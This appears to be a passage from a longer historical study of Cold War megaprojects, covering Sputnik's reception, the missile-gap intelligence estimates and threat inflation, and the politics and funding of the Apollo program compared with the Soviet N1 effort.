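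The launch did not indicate how many missiles the Soviets had or could build, and the rocket made a poor weapon. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA documents and essays, calls it unwieldy because it needed massive infrastructure. The missile could not stay fueled for long, and the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site.

Eisenhower could not have known all this in 1957, but he knew more than the public did. U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, a secret kept even from Congress, and had photographed the missile's launch site weeks before Sputnik went up. A radar in Turkey monitored the test ranges. In 1958 Eisenhower also had an aide find out why an earlier alarm about Soviet bombers had been wrong, and the findings made him more skeptical of the next alarm. All this gave him reason for doubt but not proof. The U-2 never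 covered most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles, and he halted the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests.

Eisenhower saw an advantage in Sputnik that he could not mention in public. The satellite had crossed many borders without drawing a diplomatic protest, which made it easier for the United States to send up reconnaissance satellites later. According to *One Small Ball in the Air*, the Pentagon official Donald Quarles told him four days after the launch that the Russians had unintentionally done the country "a good turn".

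### The public and Washington

Pollsters found less alarm than the newspapers implied. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the record of a meeting held a year after the launch, includes a review of the surveys by the social psychologist Donald Michael. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 percent of its sample thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. Only half of the people Gallup polled in Washington and Chicago regarded Sputnik as a blow to American prestige. In Minnesota, 65 percent believed that the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months.

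Some of this calm came from ignorance. A survey in Baltimore found that only about 17 percent of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, a share that hardly changed after weeks of news coverage. Several of the samples covered only one city or state. The Opinion Research Corporation's figures can also be read as showing more concern, since almost half of its sample thought the country was behind.

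Other accounts describe a reaction closer to panic. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* compares the effect on public opinion to that of Pearl Harbor. According to NASA, the US Information Agency (USIA), which monitored opinion for the government, reported "near-hysteria" in the United States less than two weeks after the launch. But the USIA's analysis was informal and may have mistaken the mood of the press for that of the public. The surveys are better evidence of public opinion.

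Michael concluded that if anyone suffered a trauma, it was officials in Washington. They judged public concern by the amount of news coverage, and their own alarmed statements then produced more coverage. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former secretary of the Air Force, called the launch proof of growing Communist superiority in missiles and asked for a special session of Congress. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, told his constituents that the Russians now had the ultimate weapon. In November the Soviets launched a second satellite, this one with a dog aboard, and in December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the rocket exploded on liftoff. A subcommittee led by Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, held hearings from November to January and blamed the American lag on low priority, inadequate funding and quarrels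 between the armed services over missiles.

### What the government did

The responses combined new institutions with more money for existing work.

| Response | Date | Early funding | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra defense money for missiles, warning systems and bomber bases | Early 1958 | About $1.3 billion | The Atlas ICBM had held top national priority since 1955 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), for military space and other new technology | February 1958 | About $520 million | Separate space projects in the armed services |
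| NASA, the civilian space agency | Law signed July 1958; opened in October | About $330 million in the first fiscal year | An aeronautics research agency founded in 1915 |
| National Defense Education Act, for student loans and science and language teaching | September 1958 | About $1 billion over four years | Long-standing proposals for federal aid to education |
| Larger budget for the National Science Foundation | Fiscal year 1959 | $134 million, almost $100 million more than the year before | The foundation, created in 1950 |

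Eisenhower first wanted to keep every space program in the Defense Department, because the only practical use of space he could foresee was a reconnaissance satellite. His science adviser, James Killian, and Vice President Nixon argued for a civilian agency, and he grudgingly agreed. Wolfensberger notes that the public was paying little attention by the time Congress passed the NASA bill in July 1958.

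Most of these institutions outlasted the alarm over Sputnik. NASA and ARPA, now called DARPA, still exist, and the National Science Foundation's budget had grown to nearly $500 million by 1968. The missile programs are weaker evidence that Sputnik started new projects. Atlas was already a priority, and work on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, began in 1956. Sputnik brought both programs more money and a faster schedule. Minuteman, a smaller missile that crews could store in underground silos and fire quickly, was approved a few months after Sputnik, but Air Force engineers were already working on the idea before the launch.

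### Was there a Sputnik moment?

Logsdon argues in Issues in Science and Technology that there was no "Sputnik moment" for space technology in 1957, because Eisenhower thought it unwise to compete for prestige. Logsdon dates the American surge in space to Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961.

Civilian space spending was already accelerating before Gagarin flew. NASA's budget roughly tripled under Eisenhower, from about $330 million in its first fiscal year to about $960 million in fiscal 1961, though some of the growth came from projects that NASA took over from the armed services. Kennedy then approved an increase of 89 percent, and another of 101 percent the following year. Eisenhower had refused a crash program with a deadline and a rival to beat. He wanted programs that the country could support for years or even decades, and worried about hasty efforts driven by sudden fear.

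Sputnik changed American science policy. The education act and the science foundation's larger budget are hard to explain without it, and it led to a White House post for Killian, the president of MIT. Sputnik also helped make the later race to the Moon possible. When Kennedy looked for a contest the United States might win, he had an agency with engineers and a plan for a lunar landing. Without Sputnik, that agency might not have existed in 1961.

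Sputnik also shows how much a project's priority depends on who interprets the threat. Unlike his critics, Eisenhower did not regard the satellite as a danger in itself, and he would not give a space project wartime priority. He did take Soviet missiles seriously, and spent accordingly.

### Counting missiles

The missile gap was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. Four days after the second Sputnik launch, a panel Eisenhower had appointed endorsed this fear in the secret Gaither Report, and newspapers soon reported its warnings.

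The first big forecast, of Soviet bombers, began with a Moscow air show in 1955, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint. American attachés at the show counted 28 long-range bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built twice as many, estimated the factory's output from its floor space, and predicted a force of about 500, roughly the number they thought the Soviets would need to attack the United States. CIA economists then studied the numbers painted on the bombers' tails and found that the factory was making planes in batches of five, not the ten that the Air Force forecast required.

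Sputnik gave both sides a way to end their dispute over Soviet bombers. Analysts could accept that the bombers did not exist and still believe in the Soviet plan of attack, by supposing that Moscow had switched to missiles. In November 1957 the official U.S. estimate predicted that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. According to Kaplan, no solid evidence supported the figure, and Air Force analysts had carried it over from the bomber estimates.

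Later estimates placed the danger further in the future. The figures below are for Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961, except for the main estimate of September 1961, which is for that month. The August 1960 row comes from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the main range |
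| August 1960 | 150 (the CIA's figure) | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | Same as the main estimate |

Later analysis put the real number in mid-1961 at four.

Part of the error came from comparing the number of missiles the Soviets could deploy with the number the United States planned to deploy. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, analysts projected the Soviet figure and critics made the comparison. The defense secretary did not begin giving Congress an estimate of what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960.

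There were earlier signs that the forecast was too high. By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas, pointed out that nobody could deploy hundreds of missiles after so few tests, and concluded that the CIA must be missing some. The low count could equally have meant that the forecast of hundreds of missiles was wrong, as it turned out to be. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts expected 30 to 40 tests in total and found 25. It concluded that the Soviet program was proceeding at a deliberate pace, but still thought 400 to 500 missiles possible by late 1962.

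The Soviet Union was so large that analysts could not easily prove missiles were absent. They needed photographs of every likely site, but the Soviets ended the U-2 flights in May 1960 by shooting one down. That August, the first successful American reconnaissance satellite returned more usable coverage than all 24 U-2 missions over the country combined. In photographs from the following summer, analysts identified two ICBM complexes and saw that many suspected sites had none. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had already reported that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing.

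The estimate of 21 September 1961, printed as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made a "sharp downward revision" to estimated Soviet missile strength. Analysts had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely deployment areas, so they allowed for a few undetected sites. They inferred that around 1958 the Soviets had decided to build only a small number of cumbersome first-generation missiles and wait for a better one. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the later count for that date was 91. In 1960 the CIA had predicted 400 for mid-1963 and the Air Force 700.

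### Who gained

The Air Force gained most directly from fear of a missile gap, because a large Soviet force would justify a large American one. Lanphier's company stood to sell more missiles. Symington, who had presidential ambitions, took Lanphier's claims to the director of the CIA and then to Eisenhower. Eisenhower told him that Symington's sources could not know everything, but did not mention the U-2.

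John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in his 1958 Senate race and his 1960 presidential race. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy in the dark until he took office. The Arms Control Association is less critical of him because the official numbers he received were also too high, but it quotes a judgment that he chose to believe the Air Force over the administration. On a White House recording played at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, blames the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic" people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy laughingly counts himself among those who spread it.

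Khrushchev also gained for a while. To hide Soviet weakness, he boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. The historian Timothy Naftali, speaking at the same event, said Soviet records show that the leaders feared an American attack and, from late 1959, wanted to spend less on the military and more on consumer goods. The bluff helped bring about an American build-up, which Khrushchev had reason to fear.

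Many people who believed in the missile gap had little to gain from it personally. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute working mainly for the Air Force, in 1958. In memoirs quoted by *Are you really in a race?*, he recalls working seventy-hour weeks and declining to join a generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. He and his colleagues believed they were trying to prevent a nuclear war. After 1958 RAND stopped receiving the full national estimates and relied on the Air Force's figures. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 missiles, because they did not know that some agencies expected 50.

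In his memoirs, Ellsberg says the new estimate of 1961 put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles, against about forty American ones. Belfield, who quotes the memoirs, identifies this as the June estimate, but the June figure was 50 to 100, and even the September figure was higher than four. Ellsberg's larger point still holds with the higher figures. If the Soviets had passed up their only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, they were probably not pursuing world conquest in the way he had assumed.

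Belfield suggests in *Are you really in a race?* that the mistaken race brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by perhaps five years. Five years is too much for development, because Atlas already had top priority two years before the first missile-gap estimate and became operational in September 1959, less than two years after that estimate. The argument is more plausible for the size of the stockpile.

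### Threat inflation or honest error

According to a Cato Institute chapter on American foreign policy, a speaker can inflate a threat without lying, by describing a frightening possibility and leaving out how unlikely it is. People did this with the missile forecasts whenever they quoted what the Soviets could build as though the Soviets were going to build it.

Power in Washington is divided among many people who can block a new policy, and a sense of danger helps overcome their opposition. The benefits of a military program go to a few agencies, firms and districts, which have good reason to promote it, while each taxpayer loses too little to study the question. Secrecy adds to the imbalance, because those who run the programs also control much of the information about the enemy. The same interests remain after a danger has passed, so the warnings tend to continue.

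The services' estimates were consistent with their budget interests. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would get most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimate, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. In September 1961 the Air Force still insisted on an estimate of about 50 launchers, even after every other service had accepted the new evidence.

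The main objection is that officials may have made an honest mistake. Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The Soviets had tested an ICBM first, they concealed their program and lied about it, and the United States had almost no spies in the country. A president who dismissed Khrushchev's claims as a bluff would have taken a serious risk. American intelligence had also erred in the other direction, when it predicted that the Soviets would get the atomic bomb years later than they did.

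The size of the error supports this objection. The Air Force's estimate for mid-1961 was 196 launchers too high. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was 146 too high, about three-quarters of the Air Force's error. Even the Army and Navy, which had a reason to estimate low, predicted more than ten times the real number. All four lacked evidence and believed that the Soviets wanted a large force quickly.

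This does not fully clear the Air Force, because the CIA had relied on its analysis for years and some of the assumptions they shared came from it. Comparing private documents with public speeches, usually a good test of sincerity, is less reliable here because the secret estimates were also used in the budget fight. The most likely explanation is that uncertainty caused most of the error, and that interests determined which agencies held on to the highest numbers and which numbers politicians repeated.

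### Why the build-up continued

The correction did not stop the American program. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and a fleet of Polaris submarines. By March 1963, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), analysts saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons.

The United States had respectable military reasons to continue its missile buildup. In September 1961, American intelligence analysts lowered their estimate of the current Soviet force but still judged that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers and could add 100 or more a year from about 1963. Strategists at RAND had also argued that the number of missiles on each side mattered less than whether American forces could survive an attack and strike back. Missiles in hardened silos and submarines would meet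 that need better than bombers on open airfields, whatever the size of the Soviet force.

These arguments justify building Minuteman better than they justify building a thousand of the missiles. By 1961 the Air Force wanted thousands, contractors had work under way, and Kennedy had won an election partly on the claim that the country had too few. Intelligence estimates cannot show how much each of these pressures contributed, because they record what officials believed about Soviet forces, not why they bought American missiles. But the program had supporters and purposes that no longer depended on the gap, and these remained after the gap disappeared.

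## The race to the Moon, 1961 to 1974

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he hoped to cooperate with the Soviet Union in space, and a White House task force spent his first months looking for joint projects. NASA asked for $308 million more than Eisenhower had budgeted, and Kennedy approved $126 million of the increase. NASA's planners had chosen a Moon landing as their long-term goal in 1959, but no president had approved any human spaceflight beyond Project Mercury, whose capsules carried a single astronaut.

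### The decision of April and May 1961

The Soviet pilot Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Five days later, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. On 20 April, in his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets to an orbiting laboratory, a flight around the Moon or a landing on it, or whether some other program promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

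Gagarin's flight is better documented as a cause than the failed invasion of Cuba. White House officials had been discussing how to respond to the flight for a week, since before the invasion failed, and the memorandum deals only with space. The defeat in Cuba probably made Kennedy more eager for a success somewhere, but that is an inference from the timing.

NASA had answers ready two days later. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, Hugh Dryden ruled out the laboratory because the Soviets already had a rocket that could launch one. He saw a chance of being first to send a crew around the Moon, by 1966, and first to land one, perhaps in 1967. Accelerating NASA's program to include a landing would raise its ten-year cost from $22.3 billion to $33.7 billion.

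Wernher von Braun, who ran NASA's rocket center in Alabama, explained to Johnson why the hardest goal, landing a crew on the Moon, was the best one to race for. The Soviets could put 14,000 pounds into orbit, while a Mercury capsule weighed 3,900 pounds, so they would probably win a race to any goal their existing rocket could reach. Landing a crew and bringing it home would take a rocket about ten times as powerful, which neither country had. Von Braun thought the United States had "an excellent chance" of getting there first.

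Logsdon writes in Issues in Science and Technology that the landing needed no major technological innovations, only a very expensive use of what engineers knew in 1961. Officials at the time were less sure. Von Braun wrote that larger solid-fuel rockets would not need major breakthroughs, but he was discussing only one type of engine. Dryden expected the landing to require "major developments in advanced technology", and NASA's administrator, James Webb, told a meeting on 3 May that scientists would first have to find "plenty of new answers or ideas". The engineers knew of no physical obstacle and could list what they would have to build, whereas Truman's advisers could not say as much about the hydrogen bomb in 1950. But the engineers did not yet know how the astronauts would land or what the Moon's surface was like.

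Most of the pressure for a Moon program came from Johnson. In *Evaluation of Space Program*, Johnson (1961) told Kennedy that other countries would tend to side with the power they expected to win in the long run, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space. At the 3 May meeting, with two senators in the room, he pressed Webb for a figure and a date. Webb doubted that NASA should ask for $33 billion yet, and said it would be a national disgrace to start a big program and then stop for lack of money. Johnson answered that Congress paid for large dams one year at a time and would fund the space program the same way. Asked what he would do as president, Webb said he thought he would be for a Moon shot in 1967.

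Alan Shepard made the first American spaceflight on 5 May, a fifteen-minute trip that did not reach orbit. Over the following weekend Webb and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, hurried to write a joint report before Johnson left for Southeast Asia. They wrote that the United States was ahead in space science and in military uses of space, and behind only in large rockets and in the spectacular flights that bring prestige. They did not claim that the country was in danger. They recommended a Moon landing for prestige, even though the scientific, commercial or military value of such projects might be "marginal or economically unjustified". They added that arriving after the Soviets would still be better than not going.

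Kennedy put the goal to Congress on 25 May. In its first estimates, NASA had aimed for 1967, a date that American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* connects with the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Webb asked for "the end of the decade" instead, to leave a margin. Kennedy estimated the extra cost at $7 billion to $9 billion over five years, and told Congress it would be better not to go at all than to go halfway. According to NASA's *Project Apollo*, Congress approved the first $549 million quickly and without significant opposition.

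This is the clearest case so far of a rival's success starting a megaproject. The president held back most of NASA's request in March but accepted a far larger one in May, although the engineers had learned nothing new in between. But the cause was rivalry over prestige, as the men who drafted the proposal said to one another.

### What the priority was for

In the autumn of 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's lunar program, wanted about $400 million more for the current year to bring the landing target forward by perhaps six months, but Webb did not want to ask Congress for it. Magazines reported the disagreement, and on 21 November Kennedy called both men to the Cabinet Room and recorded the meeting. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting at the White House on Human Spaceflight*, the recording stayed closed until 2001, so it is good evidence of what Kennedy said in private.

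In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, prepared by the space historian Dwayne Day, Kennedy asks Webb whether Apollo is NASA's top priority. Webb says it is only one of the top priorities. Kennedy tells him it has to be first, because coming second by six months would be very serious, while everything else NASA does can wait six or nine months. Webb suggests aiming for preeminence in space as a whole. Kennedy replies that the government has been claiming preeminence for five years and nobody believes it, because the Soviets have the bigger rocket.

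Kennedy also told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space," and compared NASA with the programs it was crowding out. The government was spending $7 million on getting fresh water from the sea and $7 billion on space, he said, and the only justification was to show that the United States had started behind and passed the Soviets.

Webb had practical objections. Failure would be worse if NASA had announced a single top priority. He also expected to lose the support of scientists, many of whom thought studying space mattered more than landing on the Moon. And he distrusted his contractors' enthusiasm for speed. Eighteen months into the program, Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people to work on the first stage of the Moon rocket, where NASA planned for 3,900, and McDonnell, which built the capsules, wanted to spend $25 million a month when NASA had allowed it $16 million. Both companies had engineers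 coming free from other work.

The Budget Bureau's draft memorandum of 13 November gave Kennedy four schedules for a Moon landing. The existing plan aimed for a first attempt in late 1967. A "crash" schedule might bring that forward to late 1966, for an extra $900 million in the current year and $800 million in the next. A slower one would aim for late 1968 and save $900 million in fiscal 1964. The bureau and Webb both preferred late 1967, partly because intelligence analysts had found no evidence that the Soviets were building a rocket big enough for a landing, or learning to assemble a lunar ship in orbit.

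Kennedy did not ask Congress for the extra money, and Holmes soon left NASA. Apollo was already the only NASA program with the government's highest priority rating, called DX, and the lunar program took three-quarters of the agency's budget. But Apollo was only partly a crash program in the strict sense. In 1961 NASA planned to develop liquid-fuel and solid-fuel Moon rockets side by side as insurance, but by that November a NASA study group had concluded that the landing did not need the solid-fuel ones. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviets and would pay a great deal to do so, but when he learned that they might not be close, he declined to pay for the fastest schedule.

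### The doubts of 1963

NASA's budget requests grew faster than Congress had been warned to expect. The agency received $1.8 billion for fiscal 1962 and $3.7 billion for 1963, and asked for $5.7 billion for 1964. Eisenhower called the race to the Moon "nuts". Many Republicans preferred military projects closer to Earth, and some leading scientists and liberals thought the money would do more good elsewhere. Congress cut the 1964 request by about 10 percent, to $5.1 billion.

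Even with the cut, NASA received nearly 40 percent more than the year before. The cut is also a poor gauge of how Congress felt about the agency. Members' willingness to stay on the House subcommittee for human spaceflight, a rough sign of how much they valued it, tracked the amount of money NASA received rather than the shortfall from its request.

Kennedy ordered three reviews of the program in 1963. For the first, in April, he asked Johnson how the program would benefit the economy, in dollars if possible, whether NASA was taking engineers away from industry, and how much he could cut without delaying the landing. Johnson, the program's strongest supporter in the government, answered in May with a defense of it. He wrote that nobody could put a dollar value on the benefits, but he listed dozens, such as better coatings for plywood. NASA's programs employed 42,000 scientists and engineers,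 or 3 percent of the national supply. Only 23 percent of the budget request was unrelated to the Moon, so there was little to cut. Johnson ended by warning that communism might control space for centuries, a much larger claim than any he had made earlier in the reply.

A second review followed in August. The third, in October, went further, covering options to slow Apollo down, drop the landing but keep the Saturn V rocket, or cancel the program.

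Between the second and third reviews, on 18 September, Kennedy recorded another conversation with Webb (John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, 2011). He sounded much less confident. He expected no landing during his presidency and no flights to show for the money when he campaigned in 1964, and he feared that without some military justification a landing would look like "a stunt". He told Webb that unless the Russians did something spectacular, they could defend the program only by putting "a national security rather than a prestige label on this".

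Kennedy already had the project and was looking for a danger to justify it, which comes close to threat inflation. But he asked how to show that the military use was real, and there was some basis for claiming that it was. Johnson's review estimated that the Defense Department would have had to pay for $600 million to $675 million of NASA's work in fiscal 1964 if NASA had not been doing it, a little over a tenth of NASA's budget request.

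Two days later, at the United Nations, Kennedy asked why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition and proposed that the two countries explore a joint expedition. Khrushchev had turned down the same suggestion in Vienna in June 1961, but by 1963 the two governments had resolved the Cuban missile crisis and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Logsdon believes Kennedy was serious, because on 12 November, when NASA was slow to produce ideas for working with the Soviets, he ordered Webb to lead the whole government's planning for cooperation. A joint flight would also have let Kennedy share the cost and answer his critics. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father had been coming around to the idea.

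Many members of Congress had voted for Apollo to beat the Soviet Union and did not want to pay for a shared trip to the Moon. NASA's 1964 appropriations law barred the agency from spending any of the money on a joint landing without the consent of Congress.

#### Was the Soviet threat already fading?

By 1963 Kennedy thought the pressure of Soviet competition had eased, or at least that voters had stopped feeling it. News that year supported the voters' view. In July the British astronomer Bernard Lovell reported, after visiting Soviet observatories, that the Soviet Union had put off a human landing for the time being. In October Khrushchev said publicly that his country had no present plans to send people to the Moon. Critics of Apollo could therefore reasonably question whether the United States had a competitor.

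But NASA's budget had also tripled in two years, which would have drawn opposition to almost any program. The Soviets' launch of the first woman into space in June 1963 did little to quiet the critics, and the Republicans who wanted more military satellites were, if anything, more worried about the Soviet Union than Kennedy was. The calmer relationship with Moscow weakened the argument from prestige just as the cost was becoming clear, and it is hard to say which did more damage to support for the program.

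Kennedy was killed on 22 November. His budget officials finished the third review a week later and concluded that none of the alternatives was better than continuing. Logsdon thinks Kennedy would probably have agreed, since he had praised the program in public the week he died. Johnson, now president, raised the idea of a joint flight with Webb by telephone on 26 November, according to the catalogue entry for the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 68* (1963), but nothing came of it. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, W. David Compton's history of the missions, records that objections to Apollo continued. But Apollo had become a memorial to Kennedy, and a politician who wanted to cancel the landing now had to argue against a dead president's promise. Steady funding after this point is therefore weaker evidence that the Soviet threat was sustaining the program.

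### The money and the polls

The figures below, from the Office of Management and Budget's historical tables, are for NASA's annual spending, which lagged behind its appropriations from Congress. The fiscal year then ran from July to June, so the July 1969 landing was in the first month of fiscal 1970.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending ($ billions) | Share of federal spending | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
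| 1961 | 0.7 | 0.8% | Gagarin's flight; Kennedy's speech |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 1.2% | John Glenn orbits the Earth |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% | Kennedy and Webb argue over priority |
| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5% | Congress cuts the request; Kennedy dies |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3% | First two-man Gemini flight |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% | **Spending peaks** |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4% | Fire kills three Apollo astronauts |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7% | First Saturn V launch |
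| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% | Apollo 8 orbits the Moon |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 1.9% | **First landing** |
| 1971 | 3.4 | 1.6% | NASA drops two more landings |
| 1972 | 3.4 | 1.5% | Nixon approves the space shuttle |
| 1973 | 3.3 | 1.3% | Last Moon flight |
| 1974 | 3.3 | 1.2% | Soviet Union halts its Moon rocket |

NASA's spending peaked three years before Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. By the time of the landing, the agency's share of the federal budget had fallen by more than half.

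In the spring of 1961, Gallup asked Americans whether they wanted to spend $40 billion, or about $225 a person, to send a man to the Moon, and 58 percent said no while 33 percent said yes. The historian Roger Launius reviewed polls from the whole decade and found that a majority consistently thought Apollo was not worth its cost, except in a survey taken around the time of the landing. Between 45 and 60 percent usually said the government was spending too much on space.

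Some of these answers depend on how the pollsters worded the question. More people will object when it mentions $40 billion than when it mentions beating the Russians, and people who enjoy the launches can still dislike the cost. Still, public opinion doesn't explain the program's rise or fall very well. Most people opposed the expense in 1961, when Congress approved it almost without argument, and Webb told Kennedy in November 1962 that NASA had won unanimous votes in both its committees and on the House floor. As after Sputnik, people in Washington took the rivalry more seriously than the public did.

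### The Soviet program

In 1961 Webb and McNamara admired how well organized the Soviets seemed to be. The Soviets had used one basic rocket and one launch site for all their space shots and kept their engineering teams together for years, while American talent was scattered among too many firms. Webb and McNamara acknowledged that luck might partly explain the appearance of a long-range plan, but they thought good planning was the more likely explanation.

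The Soviet government did not approve a landing until 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and then it divided the work. Soviet rockets came from design bureaus, state engineering organizations whose chief designers competed for the favor of political leaders. The government assigned the landing and a giant rocket called the N1 to Sergei Korolev, whose bureau had launched Sputnik and Gagarin. It gave Vladimir Chelomei, a rival whom Khrushchev favored, a separate project to fly a crew around the Moon on a different rocket. Khrushchev fell from power two months later, and officials then had to rearrange Chelomei's project.

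Korolev had also quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer. Glushko wanted to burn toxic propellants that missile crews could store for long periods, while Korolev insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen. When Glushko refused to build the engines, Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's rocket engines were small, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, compared with five on the Saturn V's first stage.

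Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over. The N1 flew four times without a crew and failed each time.

| Launch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | A fire broke out near the engines, and the control system shut them all down about a minute into the flight |
| 3 July 1969 | The rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, 17 days before the American landing |
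| June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control within a minute |
| 23 November 1972 | The first stage failed shortly before it would have finished its work |

In May 1974 the government dismissed Mishin and gave his organization to Glushko. Glushko immediately stopped work on the N1, although two more rockets were nearly ready to fly.

American engineers also quarrelled. In 1961 a joint group from NASA and the Defense Department deadlocked over whether to use solid or liquid fuel, and a smaller NASA team then settled the main design of the Moon rocket in two weeks. The argument over how to reach the surface lasted much longer. NASA had assumed that one large ship would land on the Moon and return, or that astronauts would first assemble a ship in Earth orbit. The engineer John Houbolt bypassed his superiors to argue for leaving the main ship in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small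 lander, which would save enough weight for a single Saturn V to launch the whole mission. In June 1962 von Braun surprised his own staff by endorsing Houbolt's method instead of the one they had spent the day defending. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still objected, and in September he argued about it with Webb and von Braun in front of the president and within earshot of reporters. Kennedy left the choice to Webb, who confirmed the small lander in November. The decision had taken eighteen months and was not reversed.

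The Soviet program had no one in Webb's position. Its chief designers could bypass one another by appealing to ministers, generals and party leaders, and several kept proposing other Moon rockets after the government had chosen the N1. This is probably a large reason the same rivalry produced such different results, but the Soviet program's late start and smaller budget also mattered. To save time and money, Soviet engineers never fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground, so they could only find out in flight how its 30 engines behaved together. NASA bought an isolated site in Mississippi and built stands there to test its stages before launching them.

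The two governments may not have felt the rivalry equally. Soviet leaders had been ahead until the middle of the decade and had less reason to hurry. They were also trying to catch up with an American missile force that had grown very large after 1961, and their missile and lunar programs needed the same engineers and factories. Because the lunar program was secret, they had made no promise that the public could hold them to, and after Apollo 11 they claimed they had never been racing.

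The Soviet case therefore counts against the idea that pressure from a rival is enough for a project to succeed. It also illustrates institutional momentum, since the N1 program continued for almost five years after losing its purpose in July 1969.

### Why the money fell

NASA's annual spending began to fall in fiscal 1967, so the simplest explanation, that the United States had won and had nothing left to race for, cannot explain the decline. More than 60 percent of the drop between 1966 and 1974 had happened by the end of fiscal 1969, before the Moon landing. Adjusted for inflation, the share is still more than half.

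NASA had expected Apollo's costs to fall. In November 1962 it projected that the program would need $4.6 billion in fiscal 1964 but only $1.8 billion in 1967, because by then it would have finished most of the launch pads, test stands and rocket development. It expected other projects to grow from $1.6 billion to $4.2 billion over the same years, keeping its total budget at about $6 billion. By 1963 it was projecting $48 billion for the decade, but it spent about $38 billion. The end of construction explains why Apollo's costs fell, but not why no new program took its place.

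NASA was partly responsible for the lack of an agreed goal after the Moon landing. In January 1964 Johnson asked Webb what the agency should do next. Webb disliked naming a goal before he knew politicians would support it, and the group he appointed reported a year later with a list of possibilities but no recommendation. By then Johnson had other plans for the money. In August 1968, almost a year before the landing, NASA ended production of the Saturn V.

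The Space Review's *Presidential space leadership depends on the enabling context (part 1)* attributes the decline under Nixon to the Vietnam War, slower economic growth, better relations with Moscow and a Congress controlled by the other party. The last explanation is the weakest, because a Congress controlled by Johnson's own party made deep cuts to NASA's budget request in 1967.

The Vietnam War could explain the decline in NASA's budget in the late 1960s. Between fiscal 1966 and 1969, annual defense spending rose by about $24 billion. But spending on health, education, pensions and other social programs rose by almost as much, so the war was not the only new demand on the budget. Between 1969 and 1974, defense spending fell slightly, social spending roughly doubled, and NASA's budget kept shrinking. If the war had been the main obstacle, NASA's budget should have recovered as the war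 wound down.

Domestic spending fits the whole period better, though growth in one part of the budget does not by itself force a cut in another. The government spent $135 billion in fiscal 1966 and $184 billion in 1969, and could have afforded to keep NASA at $6 billion. Kennedy had complained in 1962 that other programs were "starving to death" while he paid for Apollo, but he had paid anyway, and nobody in the later 1960s had as strong a reason to do so.

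The perceived Soviet threat affected political priority more than the actual Soviet effort did. The Soviets worked hardest on the N1 between 1965 and 1969, and Webb repeatedly warned Congress about a huge new Soviet rocket, which skeptics called "Webb's Giant". But the Soviets launched no one into space between March 1965 and April 1967, while American astronauts flew ten Gemini missions and learned to maneuver and dock in orbit. The United States appeared to be winning well before it landed on the Moon, and Congress cut NASA's budget during the years of greatest Soviet effort.

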